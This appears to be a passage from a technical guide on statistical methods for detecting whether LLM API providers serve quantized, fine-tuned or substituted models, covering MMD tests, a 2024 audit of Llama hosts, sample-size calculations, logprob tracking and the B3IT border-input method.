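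To measure power, Gao and colleagues compared five models with versions they had altered themselves. The models were Mistral 7B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The reference was the 32-bit model, and the altered versions had 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit weights, or a watermark. Each set of prompts consisted of 25 random extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1.

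With an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 per side, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It needed fewer samples than the all-substrings and one-hot kernels and two classical count-based tests. It also lost the least power as completions grew from one token to 50. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) later used the same design, with 25 prompts and ten completions each, as a baseline for identifying which model another was derived from.

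The median conceals large differences between models. These are the results for 250 completions per side, with a sixth model, Gemma 2 9B, from an additional experiment:

| Model | Power against watermark | Power against 4-bit weights | Power against 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
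| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test was hardly more likely to report a change for the 8-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B than for unchanged models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reran the test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found the same weakness. The test's power against quantized copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 5%.

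As an alternative, they trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version to tell quantized models from the originals, but accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. This included an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B, which the Hamming test had detected every time. The prompts and temperature differed, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the gap is that a classifier classifies each text alone, while the MMD test adds up small differences over hundreds of answers to the same prompts.

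In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the hardest alteration to detect was the mildest one, 16-bit weights. The Hamming test had little power against it at 250 completions and gained power only slowly with more. With enough samples, some of the tests that have the universal guarantee detected the change every time. The 16-bit and 32-bit versions seem to differ in ways that token frequencies at each position barely reflect.

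Power also depends on the prompts. The test detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B with 100% power using only French or only Spanish extracts, 11% using only English ones, and 4% using chat questions. Mixing the five languages gave the 79% in the table. A tester could not have told from the English prompts that they would work so much worse, so it is safer to use several languages and kinds of task, including the tester's own.

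Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code, with a small learning rate. The test had more than 50% power after one pass through the data (42 training steps), even when the model was trained on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore be able to detect a fine-tuned model without knowing what its provider trained it to do. Wrong temperatures were even easier to detect, and the test caught a setting of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 at least 97% of the time.

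All these results come from comparing tokens, but many APIs return only text, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so the tester then has to compare characters. This cut power against altered versions of Llama 3 8B from 100% to 62% for the watermark, from 93% to 38% for 4-bit weights and from 79% to 30% for 8-bit weights. A likely reason is that replacing a word with a longer one shifts every later character to a different position. Taking more samples makes up for the lost power. Substituting a different model remained easy to detect, with 100% power for every pair except those within the Llama family, where it could be about 75%.

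### The 2024 audit of Llama hosts

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four Llama models. They compared characters and applied the two-reference rule described earlier. They tested the 70B models on continuing Wikipedia extracts, and the 8B models also on writing code and answering chat questions. Each test used an average of ten completions per prompt. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats rejected it. Each single-task audit cost a dollar or less.

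The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every task, and Amazon Bedrock had the next-largest number of failures. Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper declares this conflict of interest and says that none of the companies saw the results before publication. The code and more than a million completions are public, so others can check the analysis.

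The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. When the researchers ran the same procedure on altered copies, it rejected the 4-bit copies of all four models every time. But it never rejected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, and it rejected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. It rejected watermarked copies between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the model. A host that passed was almost certainly not serving 4-bit weights of the kind tested, but it could have been serving an 8-bit copy of a small model.

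An API can fail the test for several reasons. The distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the 32-bit weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity may still have been serving Llama 3 8B, but at a temperature lower than the 1 the researchers requested or with a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. Either could explain why its completions varied less than the reference's.

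A mismatched prompt template in the reference can also cause a false failure. Chat models receive the user's text inside a template, and the standard one for Llama 3.1 included the current date, while the hosts' version apparently did not. The researchers noticed because their prompt token counts differed from those the APIs reported, so they switched to the Llama 3 template, which gave matching counts. Any tester who runs a local reference can compare token counts in the same way before collecting samples.

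The results apply to the services as they were in mid-2024, so a pass or failure does not show what any of these companies serves now. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints during the study.

### Does a larger distance mean a worse model?

The distance between two endpoints only partly predicts the gap in their coding scores (*R*² = 0.392). For example, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B solved 6% of the coding problems and Gao and colleagues' own 4-bit copy solved none, but the distance between them was among the largest because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

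The distance also has no direction. Some hosts that differed from the reference scored higher than it did and others scored lower.

A low accuracy score on the 20 coding problems would not have shown that a host had departed from the accepted weights. The audit accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 8B, but the 32-bit weights scored 67% and the 16-bit weights 39%. Five of the seven hosts tested scored closer to the 32-bit weights than the 16-bit weights did.

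A tester who cares only about accuracy can choose a kernel that compares only accuracy. If the single feature *φ*(*y*) is 1 when an answer passes the automatic check and 0 when it fails, the squared MMD is the square of the difference in accuracy. Groq's endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% and the reference scored 67%, so the squared MMD is 0.41², or 0.17. This test ignores changes in style and wording, but it also misses any other change that leaves the pass rate the same. For tasks that a program cannot mark, such as summaries or conversation, Gao and colleagues suggest having people read the answers when the Hamming distance is large.

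## Working out how many samples a test needs

The number of samples a test needs depends on the false-alarm rate the tester will accept, the power they want and the smallest change they need to catch. A tester with a fixed budget can use the same calculation to find the smallest change the test is likely to detect.

### A yes-or-no behaviour

Suppose a tester suspects that an endpoint now refuses a certain request more often than it used to. If the refusal rate goes from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of answers needed on each side, reference and endpoint, is approximately

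$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *α* is the false-alarm rate and 1 − *β* is the power. The two *z* values come from the normal curve and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is 7.85. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the answers.

For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 answers per side. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 per side, because answers vary most when the rate is near 50%. The last column below uses a much stricter false-alarm rate, which suits a tester with 100 endpoints to check.

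| Change in rate | Answers per side, 5% false-alarm rate | Answers per side, 0.05% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 2,210 | 5,260 |
| 5% to 10% | 432 | 1,030 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 23,300 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3,720 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 916 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many samples. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation and can simulate the power instead when the two sets of answers are correlated. Simulation is also safer when the tester expects only a handful of refusals, because the formula is unreliable in that case.

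A larger reference sample makes a test more powerful, but only up to a limit. Even with an unlimited reference, detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take 4,900 answers from the endpoint. Gao and colleagues kept the endpoint's sample at 250 completions and increased the reference from 250 to 10,000, which raised the power of the Hamming test only slightly. A large reference can still be worth collecting if the tester reuses it for many checks.

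### Comparing whole distributions

Computer scientists call the general problem closeness testing. The tester has samples from two distributions over *V* possible outcomes and must decide whether the distributions are identical or at least *ε* apart. The distance here adds up the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, so moving 10% of the probability to other outcomes gives *ε* = 0.2. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that, to be right at least two-thirds of the time, a tester needs a number of samples proportional to

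$$\max\left(\frac{V^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{V^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right)$$

For the first token of a Llama 3 completion, *V* is 128,256. With *ε* = 0.2, the expression is about 21,700, which must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Estimating both distributions in full and comparing them takes far more samples, a number proportional to *V*/*ε*², which is about 3.2 million. For completions of 50 tokens, though, the theorem's expression exceeds 10<sup>170</sup>.

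A test needs many samples to guarantee that it can detect every possible difference between any two distributions. Language models put most of their probability on a few tokens at each step, and testers mostly want to catch changes such as quantization and fine-tuning. A test using the Hamming kernel doesn't provide this guarantee, so it can work with a few hundred completions.

Being right two-thirds of the time is a low standard, but meeting a higher one takes fewer extra samples than might be expected. The sample size in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) depends on the logarithm of the permitted error probability. In the single-token example, cutting that probability from one in three to one in 2,000 roughly doubles the sample size.

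Chan and colleagues' second result, for the distance that the one-hot kernel measures, replaces the number of possible completions in the formula with the probability that two completions from the same model match. The one-hot test still fails on long completions because they hardly ever match.

### Why the MMD sample grows as one over the squared distance

MMD compares the average features of two samples. Each average has a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The statistic is the squared distance between the averages. If the endpoint has not changed, only these random errors separate the averages, so the spread of the statistic shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

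If the true averages are a distance *D* apart, the statistic centres on *D*² instead of zero. The test starts to detect the change when *D*² stands clear of the spread, which happens at about

$$N\approx\frac{c}{D^2}$$

The constant *c* depends on the kernel, the prompts, the false-alarm rate and the power. For a yes-or-no answer and the one-hot kernel, *D*² is 2(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)². A rise from 50% to 52% gives *D*² = 0.0008, and multiplying this by the 9,800 answers worked out above gives a *c* of about 7.8. A rise from 50% to 54% gives *D*² = 0.0032, so with the same *c*, detecting it takes about 2,450 answers.

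Gao and colleagues report squared distances, so an endpoint with half the reported distance of another takes about twice as many samples to detect, not four times as many. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) derive the same scaling for the best possible test on a single token. The smallest change that test can detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

Power can rise steeply with sample size. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, their test had 30% power to detect an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B with ten completions per prompt, and 96% with fifty. They put the cost of the larger test below $5 per audit.

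### More prompts or more repeats

A tester who can collect 1,000 completions could sample 1,000 prompts once each or ten prompts 100 times each. The better choice depends on whether the tester wants to know how a whole task is affected or only whether anything has changed.

For a whole task, such as answering algebra questions, the prompts are themselves a sample. Asking one algebra question 1,000 times measures the endpoint's accuracy on that question very precisely and says almost nothing about algebra. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts, *n*, when each endpoint answers every prompt *K* times:

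$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the change in average score that the tester wants to detect, *ω*² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the endpoints, and the two *σ*² terms are the variance of repeated answers to the same prompt. Repeating prompts reduces only the *σ*² terms. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, asking 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.2 points.

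Prompts that resemble each other cause a milder form of the same problem. If each group has *m* related prompts whose scores have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average score rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, called the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Scores on coding tasks from the same software repository were much less correlated (about 0.04, against 0.74 for the templates), but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 chosen at random.

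Repeating prompts is more useful when the two models are closely related, because the same prompts tend to be hard for both and the prompts' difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from random variation in the answers. An endpoint before and after a small update is a similar case, so a tester with few suitable prompts loses little by repeating them.

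One prompt can be enough if the tester only wants to know whether the endpoint has changed, because a confirmed change on that prompt shows that it has. An MMD test needs several completions per prompt, because it compares each completion only with others for the same prompt. With *m* prompts and *K* completions for each, the spread of the average statistic on an unchanged endpoint is proportional to 1/(*K*√*m*). For a total of 250 completions, five prompts with 50 completions each therefore give less than half the spread of 25 prompts with ten each.

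That calculation assumes that every prompt is equally sensitive, but sensitivity varies a great deal between prompts. If a change affects one prompt in ten, a set of five prompts misses it entirely 59% of the time, and a set of 25 misses it 7% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues found that five prompts sampled ten times each outperformed one prompt sampled 50 times. Gao and colleagues also found that power rose with the number of prompts, but they took ten completions for every prompt, so the total sample grew as well.

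A sensible compromise is to try many prompts in a pilot, then repeat only the sensitive ones in the test, using fresh completions. More elaborate schemes may not be worth the effort. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried several adaptive rules for choosing the next benchmark question, and choosing at random sometimes did better.

Longer answers don't replace more calls. The tokens within an answer depend on one another, so 200 tokens from one call are not 200 independent observations. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026) identified models by asking them for random numbers and strings, and found no stable relationship between the length they requested and accuracy.

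### Testing many endpoints at once

A tester who checks 100 unchanged endpoints at the 5% level will get five false alarms on average, and has a 99.4% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives each endpoint a threshold of 0.0005.

A permutation test with *B* reshuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(*B* + 1), so it needs at least 1,999 reshuffles to reach 0.0005. At that minimum, a single reshuffle that matches the original statistic prevents an alarm, so 20,000 is a better choice. Reshuffling takes only computing time. The stricter threshold also requires paying for about 2.4 times as many completions per endpoint to keep the same power, as the table of refusal rates shows.

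Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method guarantees only that, on average, no more than 5% of the endpoints it flags are false alarms, provided the tests are independent. The tester finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is no more than *k* × 0.05/100, then flags the endpoints with the *k* smallest p-values. If ten endpoints have p-values of 0.004 and the rest are large, this method flags all ten, while Bonferroni and Holm flag none. It works well for drawing up a list for closer inspection, but either of the stricter methods is a better choice for a tester who plans to accuse a named provider.

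The correction for multiple testing has to cover every test run, including tests of the same endpoint with different prompt sets. Gao and colleagues tested the smaller Llama models on three tasks and divided their 1% significance level by three. They did not correct for testing 31 endpoints, though their rule that half of ten repeated tests must reject makes an endpoint less likely to fail by chance. Checking one endpoint repeatedly also increases false alarms, which monitoring methods address.

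### Measuring power by simulation

No formula gives the constant *c* for a real model and a real set of prompts. A tester with access to the weights can measure the power directly:

1. Make a copy of the model with the smallest change worth catching, such as 8-bit weights.
2. Send the planned prompts to the original and the copy, and store a few thousand completions per prompt from each.
3. Draw a reference sample from the original and a test sample from the copy, both of the planned size, and run the complete test.
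4. Repeat step 3 with new draws 1,000 times. The share of runs that raise an alarm is the power.
5. Repeat step 4 with both samples drawn from the original. The share of alarms is now the false-alarm rate, which should be close to the planned one.
6. If the power is too low, increase the sample size and return to step 3.

Estimates of a test's power and false-alarm rate become more precise with more runs. If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 100 runs has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and one from 1,000 runs has a margin of about 2.5. Estimating very low false-alarm rates takes many more runs, since a test with a rate of 0.0005 produces an average of one false alarm per 2,000 runs.

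Running a test on one altered copy of a model measures the test's power against only that change. For their TinyChange benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each model, with changes of graded size. They fine-tuned the model on between one and 512 examples, removed as few as one weight in 1,024, or added random noise to the weights. They then ran 1,000 tests of each copy against the original and 1,000 of the original against itself. For tests that use logprobs, they mixed unrelated requests into each batch to imitate the fluctuations of a busy server.

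Nobody outside the provider can quantize a closed model, but a tester can still create a known change by adding a sentence to the prompt or lowering the temperature. The tester can also quantize an open model instead, but the result is only a rough guide because the Hamming test's power against 8-bit weights varies widely from model to model.

A small pilot can also set the sample size. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly errors fell over the first four queries and extrapolated, using a cautious estimate of the rate because such extrapolation tends to be optimistic. This plan used an average of about nine queries per pair of models and reached the target accuracy for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries.

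### Why an AUC of 0.9 does not settle the matter

Chauvin and colleagues treat an AUC of 0.9 as good detection. The AUC is the test's average power over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, but nobody would run a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 60%. The range from 0% to 5%, which matters in practice, contributes at most 0.05 to the total. Three tests can all have an AUC of 0.9 and differ completely in that range:

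| How the test behaves | Power at 5% false alarms | Power at 1% | Power at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed and unchanged endpoints give overlapping bell curves of equal width | 57% | 30% | 7% |
| Four changes in five are unmistakable and the rest are invisible | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| One unchanged result in ten is higher than any changed result | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row could describe a test that reacts more to bursts of heavy traffic than to any real change to the model. Such a test would be useless as a monitor, regardless of its AUC.

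The overall AUC on TinyChange also does not give the power against any particular change, because it averages over different changes, including copies fine-tuned on a single example and copies that have lost every weight. The benchmark's 1,000 comparisons of each original with itself would be enough to estimate the power at a 5% false-alarm rate and, less precisely, at 1%, but not at 0.05%.

The useful figure for choosing a test is its power to detect a specific change at a given false-alarm rate. For example, Zhang and colleagues report an average power of 85% at a false-alarm rate of 1.7% when 30% of requests go to another model.

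## Detecting small changes from a single output token

An MMD test needs hundreds of completions, which is a lot to collect from every endpoint every hour. Two newer methods request only one token at a time. Logprob tracking (Chauvin et al., 2025) uses the logprobs that some APIs return with the token. Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT; Chauvin et al., 2026) uses only the token itself.

One token can be enough to detect a change because changes such as fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout the model. The probabilities of the first token then shift slightly, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the change. Such a small shift is hard to measure by sampling, since estimating a probability near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 samples. A logprob gives the probability directly, apart from fluctuations due to server load. B3IT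 instead searches for prompts on which a slight shift in the logits changes which token the model outputs.

### Logprob tracking

The tester sends the prompt "x" and requests one token with its logprobs. The tester does this *N* times to collect the reference sample, and *N* more times later to collect the new one. Chauvin and colleagues used *N* = 10. The temperature setting doesn't matter, because the logprobs describe the distribution at *T* = 1.

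A token near the bottom of the returned list can appear in one response and be missing from the next. The method assigns each missing token the lowest logprob in that response. The token's true logprob can't be higher than this, because the token would then have been listed.

The tester then averages each token's logprob over each sample. If *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the averages for token *i* in the reference and new samples, and *M* different tokens appear in the two samples together, the statistic is the mean absolute difference:

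$$S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|a_i-b_i|$$

Suppose an API returns three logprobs, and the third token on the list changes from C to D between the two samples:

| Token | Reference average | New average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| C | −3.00 | −2.80 (filled in) | 0.20 |
| D | −3.00 (filled in) | −2.80 | 0.20 |

The differences add up to 0.70, so *S* is 0.175. The filled-in values are only rough. If the true logprob of C has dropped to −6, the method counts a change of 0.20 instead of 3. If it is still −3, the method counts a change of 0.20 when there was none. These errors don't invalidate the permutation test, because the method treats both samples the same way.

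That test reshuffles whole responses, since the logprobs within a response tend to fluctuate together. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten, so the p-value can go as low as about 0.00001. (The paper's formula for the p-value leaves out the added ones, so a tester should put them back.)

The choice of prompt matters little. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest had an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the prompt "x", which is one or two tokens long depending on the model.

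The tests on live endpoints used the 12-standard-deviation rule described earlier instead of the p-value, and compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the next 24. To count as a change, a difference also needed an *S* above 1.0, which means that the listed tokens became more or less likely by a typical factor of more than 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning probably changes their probabilities much less, so live monitoring with these settings loses much of the sensitivity the method has in the laboratory.

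### Why ties are sensitive

B3IT detects changes without logprobs by using border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first output token.

The case of two tokens shows why ties help. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by a gap *g*, the first token's probability at temperature *T* is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

A small change in the gap changes *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*. The tester sees only which token came out, and the variance of that outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one sampled token reveals about the gap:

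$$I(g)=\frac{\big[p(1-p)/T\big]^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

With *n* sampled tokens, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(*nI*), so more information means fewer samples. At an exact tie, *p* is one half at every temperature and the information is 1/(4*T*²), which grows without limit as *T* falls. For any other gap, *p*(1 − *p*) eventually shrinks much faster than *T*² does, and the information falls to zero:

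| Gap between the logits | Information at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.1 | At *T* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0045 | about 10<sup>−40</sup> |

Suppose an update moves the logit gap between two tokens from 0 to 0.05. At *T* = 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and detecting this with 80% power requires about 25,000 answers each from before and after the update. At *T* = 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%, and about ten answers each are enough. If the gap had started at 1, the model would return the first token every time at *T* = 0.01, both before and after the update, and no realistic number of samples would reveal the change.

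Chauvin and colleagues extend this to the whole vocabulary and to any small change in the weights. If a change moves token *i*'s logit at a rate *d<sub>i</sub>*, their squared signal-to-noise ratio is equal to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim p}(d_i)$$

The variance is taken over tokens drawn from the model's output distribution. It is large when the change moves the likely tokens' logits by different amounts, and zero when it moves all logits equally, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. For a change of size *ε* and a sample of *n* tokens, the best possible test has power of approximately Φ(*ε*√*n* · SNR − *z<sub>α</sub>*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and *z<sub>α</sub>* is 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

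Their main theorem, which covers small changes, describes what they call a phase transition as the temperature approaches zero. If a single token has the highest logit, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest, the ratio grows without limit unless the change moves all the tied logits by exactly the same amount. A large change can give a different token the highest logit even when one token had a clear lead, and a test at temperature zero then detects the change easily.

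Exact ties happen in practice, though they would almost never happen if logits could take any value. Chauvin and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is rounding. In the bf16 format, numbers between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so two logits that differ by less than that can round to the same value. The other is that logits fluctuate with server load, so either token can come out ahead.

The tester would find no border inputs if an engine always added numbers in the same order, because temperature zero would then give the same token every time, even for an exact tie. In that case, the tester could use a low temperature above zero.

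A temperature of exactly zero isn't interchangeable with one just above it. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes an unexplained result from 93 endpoints. As the temperature fell towards zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit, but at exactly zero the number was different for many providers. The 2026 paper suggests that hard-coded behaviour at temperature zero is the cause, while Chauvin doubts that the jump should be so large. Whatever the cause, the reference sample and later checks must use the same temperature setting.

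### How B3IT works

The method has four steps:

1. Send a random one-token prompt three times at temperature zero, requesting one token each time.
2. Keep the prompt as a border input if the three answers are not all the same. Repeat with new prompts until there are five border inputs.
3. Send each border input 50 more times and store the answers as the reference sample.
4. At every later check, send each border input three times and compare the answers with the reference.

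Taking three samples per candidate nearly minimizes the number of requests needed to find a tie. An exact two-way tie gives two different answers within three samples 75% of the time. If one candidate in 100 is such a tie, finding one takes an average of 400 requests with two samples per candidate, 399 with three and 456 with four. Four samples would be better than three only if more than three-quarters of the candidates were ties.

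Chauvin and colleagues make the comparison in step 4 with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. They average it over the five prompts. Suppose the 50 reference answers to a prompt are 25 "Yes" and 25 "No". If the three new answers are split two to one between "Yes" and "No", the distance is 0.17. If all three are "Yes", it is 0.5. If all three are a word that never appeared in the reference answers, it is 1.

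After a small change, the model usually returns the same one of the tied tokens every time. It then gives three identical answers to each of the five prompts, and the average distance is about 0.5.

### How often the answers agree by chance

An unchanged endpoint can produce the same result by chance. With an exact two-way tie, the second and third answers each have a 50% chance of matching the first, so all three agree 25% of the time. The probability that this happens for all five prompts is 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or about once in 1,000 checks. A daily check would therefore raise a false alarm about once every three years, and an hourly check about once every six weeks.

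A tester can also raise an alarm when most of the prompts give three identical answers, which catches changes that resolve only some of the ties:

| Alarm if three answers agree on | False-alarm rate | Power if all five ties collapse | Power if four collapse | Power if three collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five prompts | 0.1% | 100% | 25% | 6% |
| At least four | 1.6% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
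| At least three | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When all the reference samples are evenly split, the average distance is 0.5 if all five prompts agree and 0.43 if four do. A threshold between the two values matches the first row of the table. A threshold of exactly 0.5 would be risky because if a reference sample happened to contain 26 "Yes" and 24 "No", a collapse to "Yes" would give a distance of only 0.48.

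More uneven splits are a bigger problem. If a border input gives "Yes" 80% of the time and a change makes it always answer "Yes", the distance is 0.20 at every check. The average distance before the change was also 0.20, because three answers rarely match an 80/20 split closely. The test therefore cannot detect this change with that prompt, although it would detect a collapse to "No". For this reason, it is worth finding more than five border inputs and keeping those whose 50 reference answers are most evenly split.

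The paper's pseudocode has a simpler rule, which raises an alarm if, for any prompt, the new answers contain a different set of tokens from the reference. With exact two-way ties, this would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks, because the alarm goes off if any one of the five prompts gives three identical answers. Ten new answers per prompt would reduce the rate to 1%. Chauvin and colleagues used the average distance instead in their experiments.

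No statistic can fully make up for a shortage of data. For a two-way tie that may have collapsed to one token, the false-alarm rate and the probability of a miss provably add up to at least 2<sup>−(*n*+1)</sup>, where *n* is the number of new answers. For three answers from one prompt, this minimum is about 6%, and only more answers or more prompts can reduce it.

These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. Three requests sent in quick succession may reach the same server under the same load, and their answers will then agree more than 25% of the time. Spacing the requests out helps, and checking the endpoint against itself will show how often the answers agree.

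### Results on the TinyChange benchmark

Earlier tests of change detection mostly used a few large alterations, such as 4-bit weights. Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange to find the smallest change that each method can detect, so each step on its scale is twice as large as the one before. The 2026 paper extended the scale:

| Kind of change | Range in the 2025 paper | Range in the 2026 paper |
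|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 1 to 512 steps | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1 to 512 steps | 1 to 4,096 steps |
| Removing the smallest weights | 1 in 1,024 to all | about 1 in a million to all |
| Removing weights at random | 1 in 1,024 to all | about 1 in a million to all |
| Adding random noise to every weight | standard deviation 2<sup>−15</sup> to 1 | standard deviation 2<sup>−30</sup> to 1 |

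Each training step uses one example from a public collection of conversations between users and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose these conversations because they resemble what chat models already produce, which makes the fine-tuning hard to detect.

The 2025 paper compared logprob tracking with two other tests on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. One was the Hamming MMD test with Gao and colleagues' original settings. The other compared accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, at temperature 0.1. All three tests collected ten answers per prompt from each side of the comparison.

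| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Tokens per test, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | 48 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | about 220,000 |
| MMD | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | about 49,000 |

Logprob tracking is clearly better than MMD on this benchmark. Its lead over the algebra questions is less certain, because the benchmark covered only five models and the intervals overlap. The methods differ more in the smallest change they can detect. When Chauvin and colleagues removed weights from the models, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with only one weight in 1,024 removed, the smallest amount they tried. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed one weight in 16 removed, and MMD needed half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

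For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They tried 20,000 short prompts on each and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. One model, OLMo 2 7B, began every answer with the same token, so they used the second token instead.

With five prompts and three new answers to each, B3IT had an AUC of about 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Logprob tracking did slightly better. MMD at temperature zero reached 0.61 with the same budget and 0.88 with about 30 times as much.

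The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers more models and smaller changes, and uses 50 reference answers per prompt for every method instead of ten. The rankings also differ, with the algebra questions doing much better than MMD in the first paper but worse than MMD at detecting fine-tuning in the second.

TinyChange also leaves out several of the changes that testers worry about most, including quantization, a different inference engine and a new system prompt. Random noise in the weights is similar to the rounding errors of quantization, so good results on noise suggest good results on quantization. Some direct evidence comes from Leshin and colleagues, who also compare only first tokens but use 800 requests per check and a fixed set of prompts. In controlled trials, their method detected 8-bit quantization and a switch of engine at the first check after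 the change.

### Why LoRA changes are harder to detect

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with little compute. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so it has a low rank, meaning it can change the original matrix in only a few independent directions (eight in TinyChange).

All the methods in the 2025 paper struggled with LoRA. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B:

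| Training steps | Distance moved with LoRA | Distance moved with full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 250 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA change the model about as much as one step of full fine-tuning, which helps explain why LoRA is harder to detect than full fine-tuning after the same number of steps.

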